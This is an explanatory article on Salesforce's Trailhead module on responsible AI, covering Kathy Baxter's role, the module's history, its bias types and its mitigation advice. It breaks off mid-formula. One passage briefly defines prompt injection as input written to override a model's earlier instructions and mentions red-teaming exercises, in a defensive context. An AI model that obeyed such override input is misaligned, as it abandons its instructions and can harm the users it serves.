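# Kathy Baxter and Salesforce's Trailhead Module on the Responsible Creation of AI

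## What is the module, and where did it come from?

Salesforce's *Responsible Creation of Artificial Intelligence* is a free online course of about 45 minutes on how to build and use AI without treating people unfairly. Salesforce, an American software company, offers it on Trailhead, its public learning platform, where a short course is called a module and each lesson is called a unit. Learners who complete this module earn a badge and 400 points. Salesforce classes the module as foundational material for developers. It has four units. Three take ten minutes each and the one on recognizing bias takes fifteen, according to the Chinese edition, Salesforce's *负责任地打造人工智能*.

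Salesforce mainly sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which lets a company keep and use records of who its customers are, what they bought, and what they complained about. An admin at the customer company sets up the software, usually by adding fields and switching on features through menus and forms rather than by writing code. Einstein is Salesforce's brand for the AI features in its products. One feature scores sales leads by how promising they look, and another sorts incoming support requests by type. Both learn patterns from past examples, called training data. These examples often record past decisions about people, so a model can learn and repeat whatever was unfair in those decisions, which is roughly what the module means by bias.

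### Kathy Baxter's route into AI ethics

Kathy Baxter, the psychologist who announced the module, has two degrees from the Georgia Institute of Technology, in applied psychology and engineering psychology, according to Salesforce's *Kathy Baxter*. At Oracle, eBay, Google and then Salesforce, she studied how people use products.

Baxter gave the fullest account of what came next on Salesforce's developer podcast in 2023. In 2016 the chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that Salesforce would become an "AI first" company, and Baxter's group, which worked on the customer-support product Service Cloud, planned a chatbot as its first AI release. The same year, Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. Users fed it racist abuse, it began to produce the same, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Baxter started reading about how toxic language gets into such systems and how to keep it out. She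 passed what she learned to the chatbot team, then sought out the user researchers who worked on Einstein elsewhere in the company. She did this for about 18 months alongside her regular job.

In April 2018 Baxter went to a small conference where Richard Socher, then Salesforce's chief scientist, was giving the closing talk. He had not answered her emails, so she waited for him to arrive and gave him a three-minute pitch. He asked whether she had thought of doing the work full time. She had not, but she wrote a job description and brought it to him in August. He took it to Benioff, and six days later she had the job. By her account, she was the first person at Salesforce to work only on the ethical creation and design of products.

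Later that year, Baxter said, the company hired Paula Goldman as its chief ethics executive. Salesforce's 2020 account dates the hiring to 2019. The two dates may simply be those of her appointment and her first day at work, and Baxter's chronology is more detailed. According to Salesforce's *Meet the Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology*, the job of Goldman's part of the company, the Office of Ethical and Humane Use, is to help customers use the products ethically and to steer them away from unethical uses. Goldman's page for *Manage the Machine*, her book on working alongside AI, shows that she was still chief ethical and humane use officer when she published it in September 2026.

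The Female Quotient's *Kathy Baxter* gives a grander version of the story, in which her 2016 warnings set off a company-wide movement that grew into Goldman's office. The podcast version, with its unanswered emails and its pillar, is probably closer to how it felt at the time. The same profile lists her present title as principal architect and vice president for responsible AI and technology, as does the World Economic Forum's *Kathy Baxter*. Salesforce's *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect, Responsible AI & Tech* (2024) did not list her as a vice president in November 2024, so the promotion seems to be recent. Her message has changed little. She told The Female Quotient that people must stay in the loop to question and check what AI produces.

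### The essay behind the module

Baxter wrote down most of the module's ideas before she had the job. Her two-part essay, *How to Build Ethics into AI*, appeared on Salesforce's site on March 27 and April 2, 2018, within a few weeks of the day of the pillar and fourteen months before the module. She divided the work into three stages: creating an ethical culture, being transparent, and removing exclusion. She used "exclusion" to mean that some people are missing from, or underrepresented in, a system's data or design.

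The current text of the module's opening unit, Salesforce's *Understand the Ethical Use of Technology*, is plainly based on the essay. Both have a section headed "Create an Ethical Culture", use the phrase "end-to-end approach", and begin with diverse teams. Both also list ethical questions for each job. The product managers' question about "the business impact of a false positive or false negative in our algorithm" is worded identically in both, as are the designers' questions. The module expands the essay's four roles to six by adding content writers, who ask whether they can explain a prediction in terms a user understands, and engineers, who ask what checks or failsafes they can build in.

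The module copies from Baxter's 2018 essay, but its changes are more revealing. Baxter wrote that including more women at all levels "results in higher profits". The module says such an organization "typically has higher profits", which is a much safer claim because it only asserts a correlation. She also wrote that ethics is "a mindset, not a checklist", whereas the module recommends checklists as a way to start difficult conversations and warns that they are rarely exhaustive. The module also drops one of the essay's more demanding ideas, a "social systems analysis" that starts by asking whether anyone should build the system at all. Baxter's example was a Chicago police program that tried to predict who would be involved in gun violence. The module replaces this analysis with a section on understanding your customers, which more or less assumes that the product should be built.

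The essay's second part supplied much of the rest. It covers five types of bias, which Baxter credited to a Microsoft design team, and the module has since added more. Both texts give the example of a model that exaggerated the link between women and cooking in a photo collection, and both recommend separate algorithms for separate groups when a pattern holds only for the majority. Near its end, the essay briefly recommends a "pre-mortem", a meeting to work out in advance how a project could fail, and the module devotes a section to it. Transparency, the middle stage in 2018, has no unit of its own, but the module keeps parts of it, such as the advice to let people correct the data a company holds on them.

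This evidence doesn't establish that Baxter wrote the module. Its pages carry no byline, and Salesforce could have had someone else adapt her essay.

### Launch and revisions

Baxter announced the module on May 30, 2019, in Salesforce's *Beyond the Algorithm*. She addressed it to everyone involved in creating AI systems, including developers, designers, researchers, writers and product managers. Techzine reported that she described the audience more narrowly, as employees, customers and partners who work with Einstein. She chose a broad audience because of the spread of low-code tools, which let people build software or AI models by clicking and filling in forms. Two such tools, Einstein Prediction Builder and Einstein Discovery, were already generally available that April, according to Salesforce (2019). By then, Trailhead had more than 1.4 million learners and 14 million badges.

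The day after the launch, an industry analyst found it odd that a platform for developers was asking them to slow down (Shimmin, 2019, *Salesforce.com Asks AI-Curious Customers to First Invest in an Ethical Groundwork*). Shimmin also thought Salesforce was hinting at a penalty for those who ignored its values, since they might breach its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with its products. A longer version of the analysis in Verdict argued that the easier Salesforce makes AI to use, the greater the legal and financial exposure for the company and its customers. Verdict's analyst expected Salesforce to do "far more than render advice".

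The module has changed since. Forcetalks' *Get Smart with Salesforce Einstein*, a third-party copy dated October 12, 2021, preserves an intermediate state.

| Launch topics, May 2019 | Units in October 2021 | Units now |
|---|---|---|
| Explore the ethical and humane use of technology | Understand the Ethical Use of Technology | Understand the Ethical Use of Technology |
| Understand AI | Learn the Basics of Artificial Intelligence | (gone) |
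| Recognize bias in AI | Recognize Bias in Artificial Intelligence | Recognize Bias in Artificial Intelligence |
| Remove exclusion from your data and algorithms | Remove Bias from Your Data and Algorithms | Remove Bias from Your Data and Algorithms |
| | | Create Responsible Generative AI |

Salesforce replaced "exclusion" with "bias" in the title at some point in the first two and a half years. The new word fits the contents better, since a dataset can include everybody and still carry prejudiced labels. But the text of Salesforce's *Remove Bias from Your Data and Algorithms* still describes "removing exclusion" as both a social and a technical problem.

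The lesson on the basics of AI disappeared after October 2021. In the copy that Forcetalks preserves, the lesson explains what an algorithm and a model are, and why a builder should test a model on different data from the data that trained it. Another part of the copy describes a case from St George's, a medical school in London. In 1979 the school began to screen applicants with an algorithm that a dean had written to imitate the human assessors. It matched their choices 90 to 95 percent of the time, and so reproduced their bias by marking down applicants with non-European names. Hundreds lost their chance of an interview before anyone audited the algorithm thoroughly.

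Salesforce's *Recognize Bias in Artificial Intelligence* now briefly defines AI and refers readers to a separate badge on the fundamentals. This sensibly avoids teaching the same thing twice, but someone who takes only this module never reads what a test dataset is, which is an awkward gap in a course about catching a model's mistakes.

### The generative AI unit

The newest unit is Salesforce's *Create Responsible Generative AI*. It too was added after October 2021. It describes generative AI as new and having a "cultural moment", so it was probably written after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The rest of the module is mainly about predictive AI, which estimates an outcome from existing data. Generative AI produces new text, images or code, and Salesforce sorts its risks into four groups.

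The first group of risks, accuracy, covers fluent sentences that a model writes with no guarantee that they are true, and that users take for fact. Bias and toxicity covers models that can reproduce slurs and bigotry from human conversation. They can also amplify bias by discarding unusual data, which may be the data about under-represented communities. Privacy and safety covers models that leak personal details from their training data, and people who use AI to write convincing phishing emails or to copy a voice and get past a security check. The last group, disruption, covers harms that occur even when the technology works as intended, such as lost or altered jobs and the energy that computing consumes.

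The module then sets out five principles. Accuracy means using good data and making sure users know that an output may be wrong. Safety means assessing for bias and robustness, protecting personal information, and adding guardrails, such as sending generated code to a test area before it goes live. Honesty requires getting consent for the data that trains a model and telling people when they are dealing with an AI. Empowerment means deciding which tasks to automate fully and where AI should only support a person's judgment. Sustainability includes choosing smaller, well-trained models where they do the job better than large ones. Baxter helped shape the company's thinking on these issues; she and Goldman wrote Salesforce's guidelines for trusted generative AI, as beSpacific noted, quoting TechRepublic.

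Salesforce then describes its own safeguards. The Einstein Trust Layer is a set of privacy and security controls in the platform. "Mindful friction" is a deliberate interruption that makes a user stop and think. For instance, the software flags a possibly toxic reply and prompts the support worker to review it before sending. In red teaming, testers try to make a product misbehave before outsiders do. One method is prompt injection, where the tester writes an input meant to override the model's earlier instructions. The acceptable use policy bans facial recognition and passing bots off as human.

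Most of this material describes what Salesforce does. It mentions red teaming without explaining how to do it, and its advice for learners' own work is limited to two general practices, collaborating across teams and institutions and bringing in varied perspectives. It also includes no results, although the company has some. In a filing on an OECD transparency site, Salesforce reported 19 internal and 2 external red-teaming exercises by September 2024. It said that pre-launch testing had cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35 percent in one marketing feature, and that work with a partner firm had reduced biased outputs in generated content from 69 percent to 4 percent. These are the company's own figures, but they would have given learners some idea of how often such systems go wrong before testing.

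The module now has a larger gap, which is that none of its four units discusses AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Salesforce lists the module on eight trails, its recommended sequences of courses, and four of those trails have "the Agentic Era" in their names. In the generative AI unit, "agent" refers to a human in customer support. Salesforce covers its principles for responsible agentic AI in its *Trusted AI Impact Report*, but has not added them to the module. A learner who comes from one of those four trails will read about predictive and generative models, but not about what to check when a model can take actions.

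### The exam and the badges

For a time, the module also helped people study for an entry-level Salesforce credential, the AI Associate. Ethics made up 39 percent of the exam. Salesforce's study guide, *Examine the Ethical Considerations of AI*, referred candidates who were unsure about bias to this module, and those unsure about premortems to the module's unit on removing bias.

Salesforce has retired the exam. Marshall (2025), in *Salesforce AI Associate Certification Retirement*, gave the date as February 2, 2026, and Salesforce's *AI Associate* confirms the month. Morgan, in *Salesforce Retires the AI Associate Certification*, reported that many in the Salesforce community had thought the exam too lightweight to prove much. His colleague Tim Combridge was sorry to see it go, because it was a cheap, closed-book test for beginners and its replacement, Agentblazer Status, has no such test.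 Agentblazer Status centers on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, and Salesforce has announced that 100,000 people hold the program's first level.

The module is still in use, and Salesforce's *Build Your Admin AI Skills with These New Trailhead Modules* recommends it to admins. Salesforce does not appear to have published how many people have finished it. The nearest figure, in TechTalent.ca, is more than 2.6 million AI and data badges since June 2023, which includes badges for Trailhead's other AI and data courses.

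## What does the module teach about bias?

The module opens with three definitions of bias. Salesforce defines it as "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". The system must depart from its intended function because of an inaccurate assumption in the machine learning process. Salesforce also gives the statistical definition, a systematic deviation from the truth, and one from the researcher Kate Crawford, judgment based on preconceptions or prejudice instead of an impartial look at the facts.

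Those two conditions make Salesforce's definition too narrow for its own course. The St George's algorithm worked as the dean intended, and it was unfair because it copied unfair assessors. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this historical bias and say it can arise even from perfectly measured data. In 2018, women ran 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5 percent women would be accurate, but people could still reasonably object to it. The entry on algorithmic bias in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, avoids this problem by defining bias as unjust, inaccurate or unequal outcomes linked to traits such as race or gender.

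Salesforce defines a fair decision as one free of self-interest, prejudice and favoritism, and concedes that perfect fairness is nearly impossible. It credits a panel at a 2018 computing conference with a list of "over 21 definitions of fairness". The likely source is Narayanan (2018), *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, which has one author and, judging by its title, exactly 21 definitions. Narayanan argued that these mathematical definitions reflect values and that satisfying one can mean giving up another. In the standard example, given in *The Fairness Field Guide*, a lender can't give two groups equal rates of wrongful approval, equal rates of wrongful refusal and equally reliable approvals all at once, unless its model is perfect or the groups repay at the same rate. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, applied twenty definitions to a single case and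 found it fair under some and unfair under others. Salesforce tells learners to ask whether a decision falls harder on some groups, and to decide whether to protect them even if that disadvantages the majority, but it doesn't mention that the definitions conflict.

In the module, Salesforce then asks whether bias can ever be good. Its example is a drug company that advertises a prostate cancer drug only to men, believing it is sparing women an irrelevant advertisement. Salesforce objects that the company may miss other people who could need the drug, such as transgender women. The objection is fair, but the problem is that the company used gender, a poor proxy, to guess who has a prostate. Had it guessed correctly, the targeting would be neither an error nor unfair, so it wouldn't count as bias under Salesforce's definition. Writing for NIST, the US standards agency, Schwartz, Vassilev and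 colleagues (2022) answer the question more directly in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that some bias is deliberate and useful, as when an online shop models its customers' tastes.

### The seven types

Salesforce lists seven types of bias in the second unit. Measurement or dataset bias covers wrong or oversimplified labels and groups that appear too often or too rarely in the data. In the unit's example, an image classifier trained on photos of black dogs and white or brown cats labels a white dog a cat.

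Association bias comes from data that people have labeled according to stereotypes. For example, a search for "toys for girls" brings up dolls, princesses and cooking sets, while "toys for boys" brings up superheroes and construction sets. The stakes are higher in content moderation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which annotators marked tweets in African-American English as toxic far more often than equivalent tweets in standard English. Models trained on those labels then moderated Black users more harshly.

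Salesforce extends the toy search example to explain what it calls confirmation bias. Shops base their recommendations on past purchases, which mostly depend on what shoppers have seen. A shopper who never sees a superhero in the girls' section probably won't buy one there, and the sales data will then seem to show that girls don't want superheroes.

Automation bias, in the module's words, "imposes a system's values on others". The module's first example is a 2016 beauty contest judged by an AI, which had trained mainly on pictures of white women and picked mostly white winners. The second example predates AI. From the mid-1950s Kodak sent photo labs a picture of a fair-skinned employee, Shirley Page, for calibrating skin tones. Her skin and that of the white models who followed her became the standard for everybody's photographs. Kodak began testing a wider range of skin tones in the 1970s.

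Societal bias reproduces the results of past prejudice. In the 1930s a US housing policy marked some neighborhoods in red as hazardous, and banks often refused cheap home loans to minority residents there. This practice, known as redlining, still affects who lives where, so a zip code can act as a proxy for race in a model that has no field for race. Survivorship bias comes from studying only those who got through a selection. For example, a hiring director who wants to know whether a university produces good employees may look only at its graduates on the staff and overlook those the company rejected or fired. Interaction bias arises when users deliberately corrupt a system, for instance by teaching a chatbot bad language.

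### How bias gets in

Salesforce lists four ways bias can enter an AI system. The first is assumptions. Before a model exists, builders decide what to make, for whom, and whose data to collect, and even well-meaning people can't foresee everyone's experience. The second is training data. If a company has always hired from the same universities, a hiring model will learn to treat their graduates as the best candidates. The third is the model itself, where bias can come from the factors builders let it use, such as age, race or gender. The last is human intervention "or lack thereof". Someone who deletes records, changes labels or drops a factor can add or remove bias, and doing nothing can let existing bias through. Customer feedback belongs here too, because the system learns when a customer ignores a recommended book or clicks a thumbs-up.

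In the same passage, Salesforce says bias can also enter through the social context in which people use a system, but none of the four headings covers this.

Under the third heading, Salesforce warns about proxies, fields that stand in for a protected characteristic. Baxter described one on Salesforce's developer podcast. When the team behind the lead-scoring feature added explanations of the scores, it found that the best predictor of a good lead was the first name John. Baxter said that John is the most common man's name in the US and that the data contained far more men than women, so the name was a proxy for gender. This explanation is incomplete, because a name can be common in the data without predicting good leads. Leads called John must also have done better than other leads, perhaps because salespeople had pursued men harder or closed more deals with them.

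The team removed first and last names from the model, and Baxter said that Salesforce doesn't use names in any of its models. She didn't say whether anyone checked what the remaining fields revealed. A job title or industry could reveal some of the same information as a name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this happening with a hiring tool at Amazon, which used other proxies after gendered terms were removed.

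### Two kinds of loan error

The module includes a short lesson on errors among its types of bias. In its example, a bank uses AI to predict who will repay a loan. If the model predicts repayment and the borrower defaults, that is a false positive, or type 1 error. If it predicts default for someone who would have repaid, that is a false negative, or type 2 error. Salesforce notes that a cautious bank's model will lean toward false negatives, which harm people who would have repaid.

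The lesson leads up to bias but does not cover it. Bias appears when errors fall more heavily on one group, which a bank could easily miss. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a loan and 800 of them would repay it, but the model refuses 220 of those 800.

| Invented example | Would repay | Wrongly refused | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 640 | 100 | 16% |
| Group B | 160 | 120 | 75% |
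| All applicants | 800 | 220 | 27.5% |

The model approves 84 percent of the good applicants in group A and 25 percent of those in group B. It badly fails a common test of fairness, equality of opportunity, which requires those two rates to match. A manager who sees only the bottom row would miss this gap and think the model is cautious.

A real bank would struggle to fill in this table because it rarely learns which of the people it refuses would have repaid. This is another example of the survivorship bias the module describes, though Salesforce doesn't make the connection. Baxter's 2018 essay for Salesforce did compare errors by group. It cited ProPublica's finding that Compas, a program that predicts reoffending, more often wrongly rated black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. The module's bias unit would be better if it included that example.

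### The cooking photos

The unit ends by warning that AI can magnify bias. In Salesforce's example, a photo dataset had 33 percent more women than men in cooking scenes, and the algorithm amplified this to 68 percent. Zhao, Wang and colleagues reported these numbers in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), after studying a model that labels who is doing what in photos of 212 human activities.

| Person cooking | Women | Men | Gap |
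|---|---|---|---|
| Training photos | 67% | 33% | 34 points (the paper has "over 33%") |
| Model's labels on new photos | 84% | 16% | 68 points |

So 33 and 68 are gaps in percentage points. The training photos had two women cooking for every man, and the model's labels had more than five. Salesforce's wording understates the bias at both stages. Taken literally, "33 percent more women than men" would mean about 57 women for every 43 men. Baxter made the same mistake in her essay, and the paper's abstract makes the mistake easy by calling cooking "over 33% more likely" to involve women.

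Cooking was also an extreme case. The model raised women's share of the cooks by 17 points, while the average amplification across all activities was 5 points. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

Amplification can happen when a photo is unclear, such as one that shows a pan and a pair of hands but no face. If two thirds of the cooks in the training photos are women, a model trained for accuracy does best by labeling the cook in every such photo "woman." With enough unclear photos, the share of women in its labels rises well above two thirds. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) breaks amplification down into the two errors from the loan lesson. In automated scoring of students' work, the score gap widens when native speakers get more undeserved high scores and English learners get more undeserved low ones.

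Later researchers found that the size of the effect depends a good deal on how it is measured. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reexamined the second dataset Zhao and colleagues had used, a collection of everyday scenes. The model had labeled 75.6 percent of the people as men when the true figure was 71.2 percent. After Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cutoff to correct this, the average amplification fell from 4 points to 0.1. They didn't repeat this for the cooking photos, so the 84 percent figure is unchanged, but the result suggests that a single badly set cutoff can account for much of a high average.

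In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) introduced a controlled bias into image data. They inverted some images, like photographic negatives, and made inversion more common in one category than in the other. Models generally amplified the bias more as the data became more biased. Amplification was greater in models that were too small or too large, and it appeared mainly when a model could recognize the group more easily than the category it had to predict. When the category was easier to recognize, the model weakened the bias early in training. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) explains mathematically how design choices such as model size interact with the data.

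In her essay, Baxter blamed amplification on "discriminative" models, which sort things into categories, rather than generative ones. The module has dropped that explanation, which is an improvement because generative models can amplify bias too. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared the images that Stable Diffusion, a generative model, produced for 62 occupations with the images it was trained on. At first the model seemed to widen gender imbalances by 12.6 points on average. But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual, as in "female mechanic", and the researchers' prompts never mentioned it. When they compared the prompts with similar captions that had no gender words, the figure fell to 4.4 points. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) adds that the settings used to generate an image can raise or lower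 bias without retraining the model.

The evidence on chatbots is less reassuring. According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), studies typically find that language models exaggerate the biases in their training data and have some new ones, such as a preference for text written by other language models. Salesforce's general claim that biased data "often" leads to amplified bias is therefore sound, but its example, though real, is badly worded and far from typical.

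### Where the list comes from, and how it compares

The module's list of biases grew out of *How to Recognize Exclusion in AI*, a Microsoft post by Chou, Murillo and Ibars that Baxter credited in her essay. Microsoft's *In Pursuit of Inclusive AI* sets out the same five biases: dataset, associations, automation, interaction and confirmation. Salesforce added societal and survivorship bias. Microsoft meant its list as a prompt for designers, and gave each bias a story about children and a "stress test", such as asking whether the training data include everyone in the customer base. Salesforce kept the categories but dropped the tests, which were probably the most useful part for a beginner.

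The module's odd use of "automation bias" also comes from the Microsoft list. Microsoft used the term for automated decisions that override social and cultural considerations, and gave the example of photo filters that lighten skin. Baxter redefined it as forcing the majority's values on the minority. In research on how people work with machines, automation bias means relying too much on automated advice. NIST's glossary includes a closely related term, "automation complacency", and Suresh and Guttag mention automation bias as a problem that can arise when people interpret a model's output. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased AI copied its racial preferences almost exactly.

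Salesforce's customers run that risk because a salesperson who trusts a lead score may never call the people at the bottom of the list. The module's generative AI unit offers a partial remedy, "mindful friction", but a learner who later looks up "automation bias" will find that the term describes a different problem from the one the module taught.

The other types match research terms more closely, though the names often differ. The right-hand column below gives the closest term in Suresh and Guttag's paper or NIST's glossary.

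| Type in the module | On Microsoft's list? | Closest research term for the module's example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement or dataset | Yes | Representation bias |
| Association | Yes | Societal bias |
| Confirmation | Yes | Feedback loop bias |
| Automation | Yes | Representation bias (beauty contest); evaluation bias (Kodak) |
| Societal | No | Historical bias |
| Survivorship | No | Survivorship bias |
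| Interaction | Yes | User interaction bias |

NIST sorts about 50 named biases into three families: systemic, statistical and computational, and human. That is too many to learn in a fifteen-minute unit, and Salesforce was right not to try to teach them all. The unit's seven short stories are much easier to remember, and the ones about zip codes and first names could help an admin avoid a serious mistake.

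Suresh and Guttag's framework is the fairer comparison, since it is about as short. It lists six sources of harm, or seven in the 2021 version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, arranged by the stage of a project at which each arises. Three of the original six have no clear place on Salesforce's list. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that differ. For example, the results of a blood test that doctors use to monitor diabetes vary with ethnicity and sex, so a single model may suit no group well even if the data represent all of them equally. Evaluation bias comes from testing a system on people who don't represent those it will be used on. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 percent of the faces in two common test sets, so a face-analysis system could perform poorly on them and still score well. Deployment bias comes from using a system for something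 other than its purpose, as when a judge sets the length of a sentence with a tool that predicts reoffending.

The more serious loss is in the first type on the list, dataset bias, which combines two problems that need different solutions. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She collects more photos of women and it improves. A colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job, so he also collects more data on women, but his model doesn't improve. It learns from ratings that people gave to past candidates, and if those people were prejudiced, more of their ratings will only teach it the same prejudice. Someone who has taken the module would call both problems dataset bias, and could easily waste weeks collecting data that doesn't help.

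## What does the module tell people to do about bias and exclusion?

Most of the practical advice is in two units. The opening unit covers the company and its teams, and the unit on removing bias follows a project from planning to the years after release. There, Salesforce admits that "you can't magically de-bias your training data" and calls exclusion a social problem as well as a technical one. That is right, and more candid than a software vendor needs to be. Cleaning the data would not fix the job ratings in Suresh and Guttag's example, so somebody has to ask who gave the ratings and why.

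### Culture comes first

Salesforce starts with the company itself, because it sees teaching ethics in an unhealthy company as like planting a healthy tree in a blighted orchard. It recommends diverse teams, and tells companies that can't hire more widely to seek feedback from underrepresented groups among their staff and customers. It then gives separate questions for each of six roles. The right-hand column below applies these questions to an invented model that scores sales leads.

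| Role | Question in the module | What it might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | What does a false positive or false negative do to the business? | A good lead with a low score is a lost sale |
| Researcher | Who does the system affect, and how could people abuse it? | Salespeople use low scores as an excuse to ignore a region |
| Designer | What defaults and assumptions am I building in? | Sorting by score hides the bottom of the list |
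| Data scientist | What happens to users if I optimize the model this way? | Training on past deals favors the kinds of people who bought before |
| Content writer | Can I explain the prediction in the user's terms? | Nobody can say why a score is low |
| Engineer | What checks or failsafes can I build in? | An alert when one region's scores suddenly drop |

These questions are more useful than the general advice because each is addressed to someone who can act on the answer. The product manager's is the weakest, since it is only about the business. In her 2018 essay for Salesforce, Baxter pointed out that a 1 percent error rate can look excellent and still do extreme harm to the people in that 1 percent. At a small company one admin may do all six jobs, and the module advises that person to take on several roles and look for outside expertise.

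Companies usually reward sales, new customers and user engagement, which can work against ethical decisions. Salesforce therefore suggests "ethical bounties", modeled on the payments that software companies make to people who report security flaws. Employees would earn them by reporting features or decisions that harm people or contradict the company's values. Sales staff could earn rewards for raising concerns about a deal. The module also recommends an anonymous way to report concerns, checklists to prompt discussion, and a review board for disputes. Salesforce's own board comments on the company's models, training data and applications. Finally, teams should write down what they decided and why, so that later teams act consistently.

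The module would be more useful to its audience if it separated the steps an admin can take right away, such as starting a checklist and a written record, from those an admin can't take, such as setting up a bounty scheme or a review board.

### The premortem

Salesforce recommends a premortem once there is a plan, because people hesitate to voice doubts while everyone is excited about a new project. It explains this purpose well but doesn't explain how to run a premortem. The unit's stated objective is to reduce interaction bias, the kind that users cause by manipulating a system, but Salesforce never connects the exercise to that objective. The objective is probably left over from Baxter's essay, where she recommended the exercise for finding ways that people could abuse an AI system.

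*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) gives the missing steps. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons that would normally seem impolite to mention. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one new reason, and they keep going until the leader has them all. Afterward, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

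In a premortem, people assume the project has already failed, so they are expected to find fault with it. In an ordinary review, anyone who says what might go wrong can seem disloyal. Klein describes a military software project in which a man who had kept quiet through a long kickoff meeting said that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

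The evidence for the method is weaker than its popularity suggests. Klein cited a 1989 study as showing that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants gave about 30 percent more reasons, and that the study didn't assess the quality of those reasons.

Klein later helped test the method in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), which asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu under five conditions. By Collins's account, a premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. After the students had proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement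 only if the students had overrated the plan, and confidence ratings can't show whether they had.

*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also found a drop in confidence, among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who did the exercise alone did not differ significantly from those who did it in groups. That is mildly encouraging for an admin without a team, though the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

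A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, is better evidence because it measured the quality of the ideas. The researchers divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into small teams and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges, who didn't know which method each team had used, found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes. The premortem teams were also more likely to spot the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real case behind the exercise.

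Acting on the list seems to be harder. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure. Excessive complexity was among the main ones, yet few teams simplified their games. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies with 2,345 people, who were mostly predicting sports results or setting health goals. Premortems reduced overconfidence but led people to blame outside causes such as bad luck, and did not affect whether people acted to improve their results. An AI team could easily blame its data supplier or hostile users in the same way.

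None of these experiments dealt with bias in AI, where teams also face the problem that they can list only the failures their members can imagine. Newer tools may help. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several, including Farsight, which shows developers reports of past AI incidents related to what they are building.

### Who is missing from the data?

Salesforce tells teams to deal with duplicates, extremes and outliers in their data using CRM Analytics, its data analysis product, or a similar tool. Duplicates are easy to handle, but outliers are riskier because an unusual record may be a typing error or one of the few records from a small group. In the module's unit on generative AI, Salesforce warns about discarding unusual data, but it never explains how to tell these two cases apart.

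When people are missing altogether, the module advises looking for "unknown unknowns", which are wrong predictions that a model makes with high confidence. Known unknowns are wrong predictions made with low confidence. They are easier to catch because a company can have someone review every low-confidence prediction, but it has no obvious reason to review one made with 95 percent confidence.

Baxter's essay credited the idea to researchers at Stanford and Microsoft. They are evidently Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, whose paper also contains the module's example of the white dog that a model takes for a cat. Their method relies on confident errors coming in clusters:

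1. Choose the category in which a wrong prediction would be costly, and collect the items that the model confidently put there.
2. Sort those items into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores.
3. Check one item from each group with an "oracle", a person or other source that knows the right answer.
4. Spend the remaining checks mainly on groups that have produced errors, but keep trying groups with few checks so far.

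The researchers tested this on 25,000 photos of cats and dogs, after training a model only on black dogs and cats that weren't black. They limited themselves to checking a fifth of the photos that the model had labeled "cat" with high confidence. The method repeatedly selected photos from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and mostly skipped the white cats. It did better than checking photos at random or starting with those where the model's confidence was lowest.

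This suits an admin in one respect, because it requires no access to the training data or the model's inner workings. But it does require a confidence score for every prediction, records detailed enough to tell the groups apart, and a source of right answers. Right answers are harder to get for leads than for pictures of dogs, because nobody knows whether a lead that no salesperson called would have bought. The module includes none of the four steps, so an admin who took its advice would have little idea where to begin. An admin could try a crude version, such as calling a random sample of the lowest-scored leads in each region, but learners would have to think of it themselves.

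### Different algorithms for different groups

A pattern that holds for most people may not hold for a minority. Baxter's essay told readers to "create different algorithms for different groups", and the module has softened this to "consider creating" them. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) argues for separate models with an extreme example, in which a high value in some field always means success in the majority group and failure in the minority. The most accurate single linear model, which just adds up weighted fields, classifies everyone in the majority correctly and everyone in the minority incorrectly. No single linear model can beat chance in both groups, but a separate model for each group would make no mistakes.

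Their method trains several candidate models for each group. It then chooses the combination with the lowest "joint loss", a score that can count both errors and unequal treatment, such as approving a larger share of one group than another. The system's designer has to state how much accuracy to give up for equality.

Small groups are a problem because a separate model may have too little data to learn from. Dwork and colleagues borrow data from everyone else at a discount. For each group, they look for the model that minimizes

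errors in the group + θ × errors in all other groups,

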